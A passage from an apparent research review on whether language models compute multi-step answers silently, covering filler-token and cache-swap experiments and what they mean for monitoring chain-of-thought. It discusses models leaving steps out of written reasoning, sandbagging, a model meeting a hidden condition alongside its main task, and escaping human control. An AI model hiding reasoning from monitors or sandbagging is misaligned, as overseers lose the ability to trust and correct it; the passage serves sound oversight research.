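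Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these filler positions by swapping their key-value cache, the vectors a transformer saves at each position and layer for attention to use at later positions. They took the cached vectors from one question's filler positions and inserted them into the model's run on another question, which had the same number to add but a different fact. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's predictions for the second question and became the output in 13% of cases. With equations as filler, it rose from 236th to 15th and became the output in 6% of cases.

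Most answers therefore didn't switch, which makes sense because the final token can still attend to the original question. The swap also moves everything else stored at the dots, perhaps including the name of the person whose age is needed, or the finished sum. A narrower test used the atomic numbers, which tend to be readable at different filler positions. Inserting only the 12 positions (of 53) where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of inserting them all. But the element's name may well be at the same positions as its number, so this test doesn't isolate the retrieved fact.

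In DeepSeek's wrong answers to the atomic-number questions, both numbers were still readable, but their sum was missing. The same was roughly true without filler. This suggests that failures on this task come from the second step, not from missing intermediate values. In the equations without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answer position one after another, at increasing depth. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order of depth but spread out over the filler positions. Filler seems to help by spreading the same one-pass computation over more positions, not by turning it into a series of written-style steps.

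None of this directly tests a second hop that looks up another stored fact. The second step is arithmetic in three of the tasks and spelling in the fourth, and a network may store those skills in different layers from facts about people. Greenblatt's questions do need a second stored fact, but Gemini's vectors aren't public. Researchers could test this by similarly decoding the filler positions in an open model that gains from filler, using two-hop questions about familiar people.

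### The consequence for monitoring written reasoning

One proposal for overseeing AI systems is to read their chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This works best if a model can't do much without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues argue that two-hop recall is so basic that if models fundamentally couldn't do it silently, many complex tasks would also require written reasoning. Newer models' scores make this less reassuring for short chains of facts. A model's written reasoning may leave out steps it can work out silently and still look complete.

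The scores also suggest that the limit depends on whether a model has to recall the facts or can read them in the prompt. From memory, the open models in *ImplicitHop* almost never got beyond three hops. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 81% of the four-hop questions and 58% of the five-hop ones. An AI agent usually works with documents and tool results in its prompt, so tests of recall from memory probably underestimate how much it could infer without writing out its reasoning.

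Subramani offers guesses about how many hops harmful behaviour would need. Simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) might need three or fewer, while escaping human control would need many. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler also helped Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a simple hidden condition without losing accuracy on its main task, but they don't claim that this would get past a monitor in a realistic case.

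Brauer and colleagues argue that reading the network's vectors could partly make up for what the text leaves out. They limit the claim to tasks like theirs, where each intermediate value is a number or a name and the model has no reason to hide it. A plan or an intention may not correspond to any single word. Outside auditors also can't use the method on closed models, because it needs the internal vectors. The method relies on the logit lens, which would miss a bridge that the network uses but no longer represents as a word, as happened in the small transformers of Ye and colleagues.
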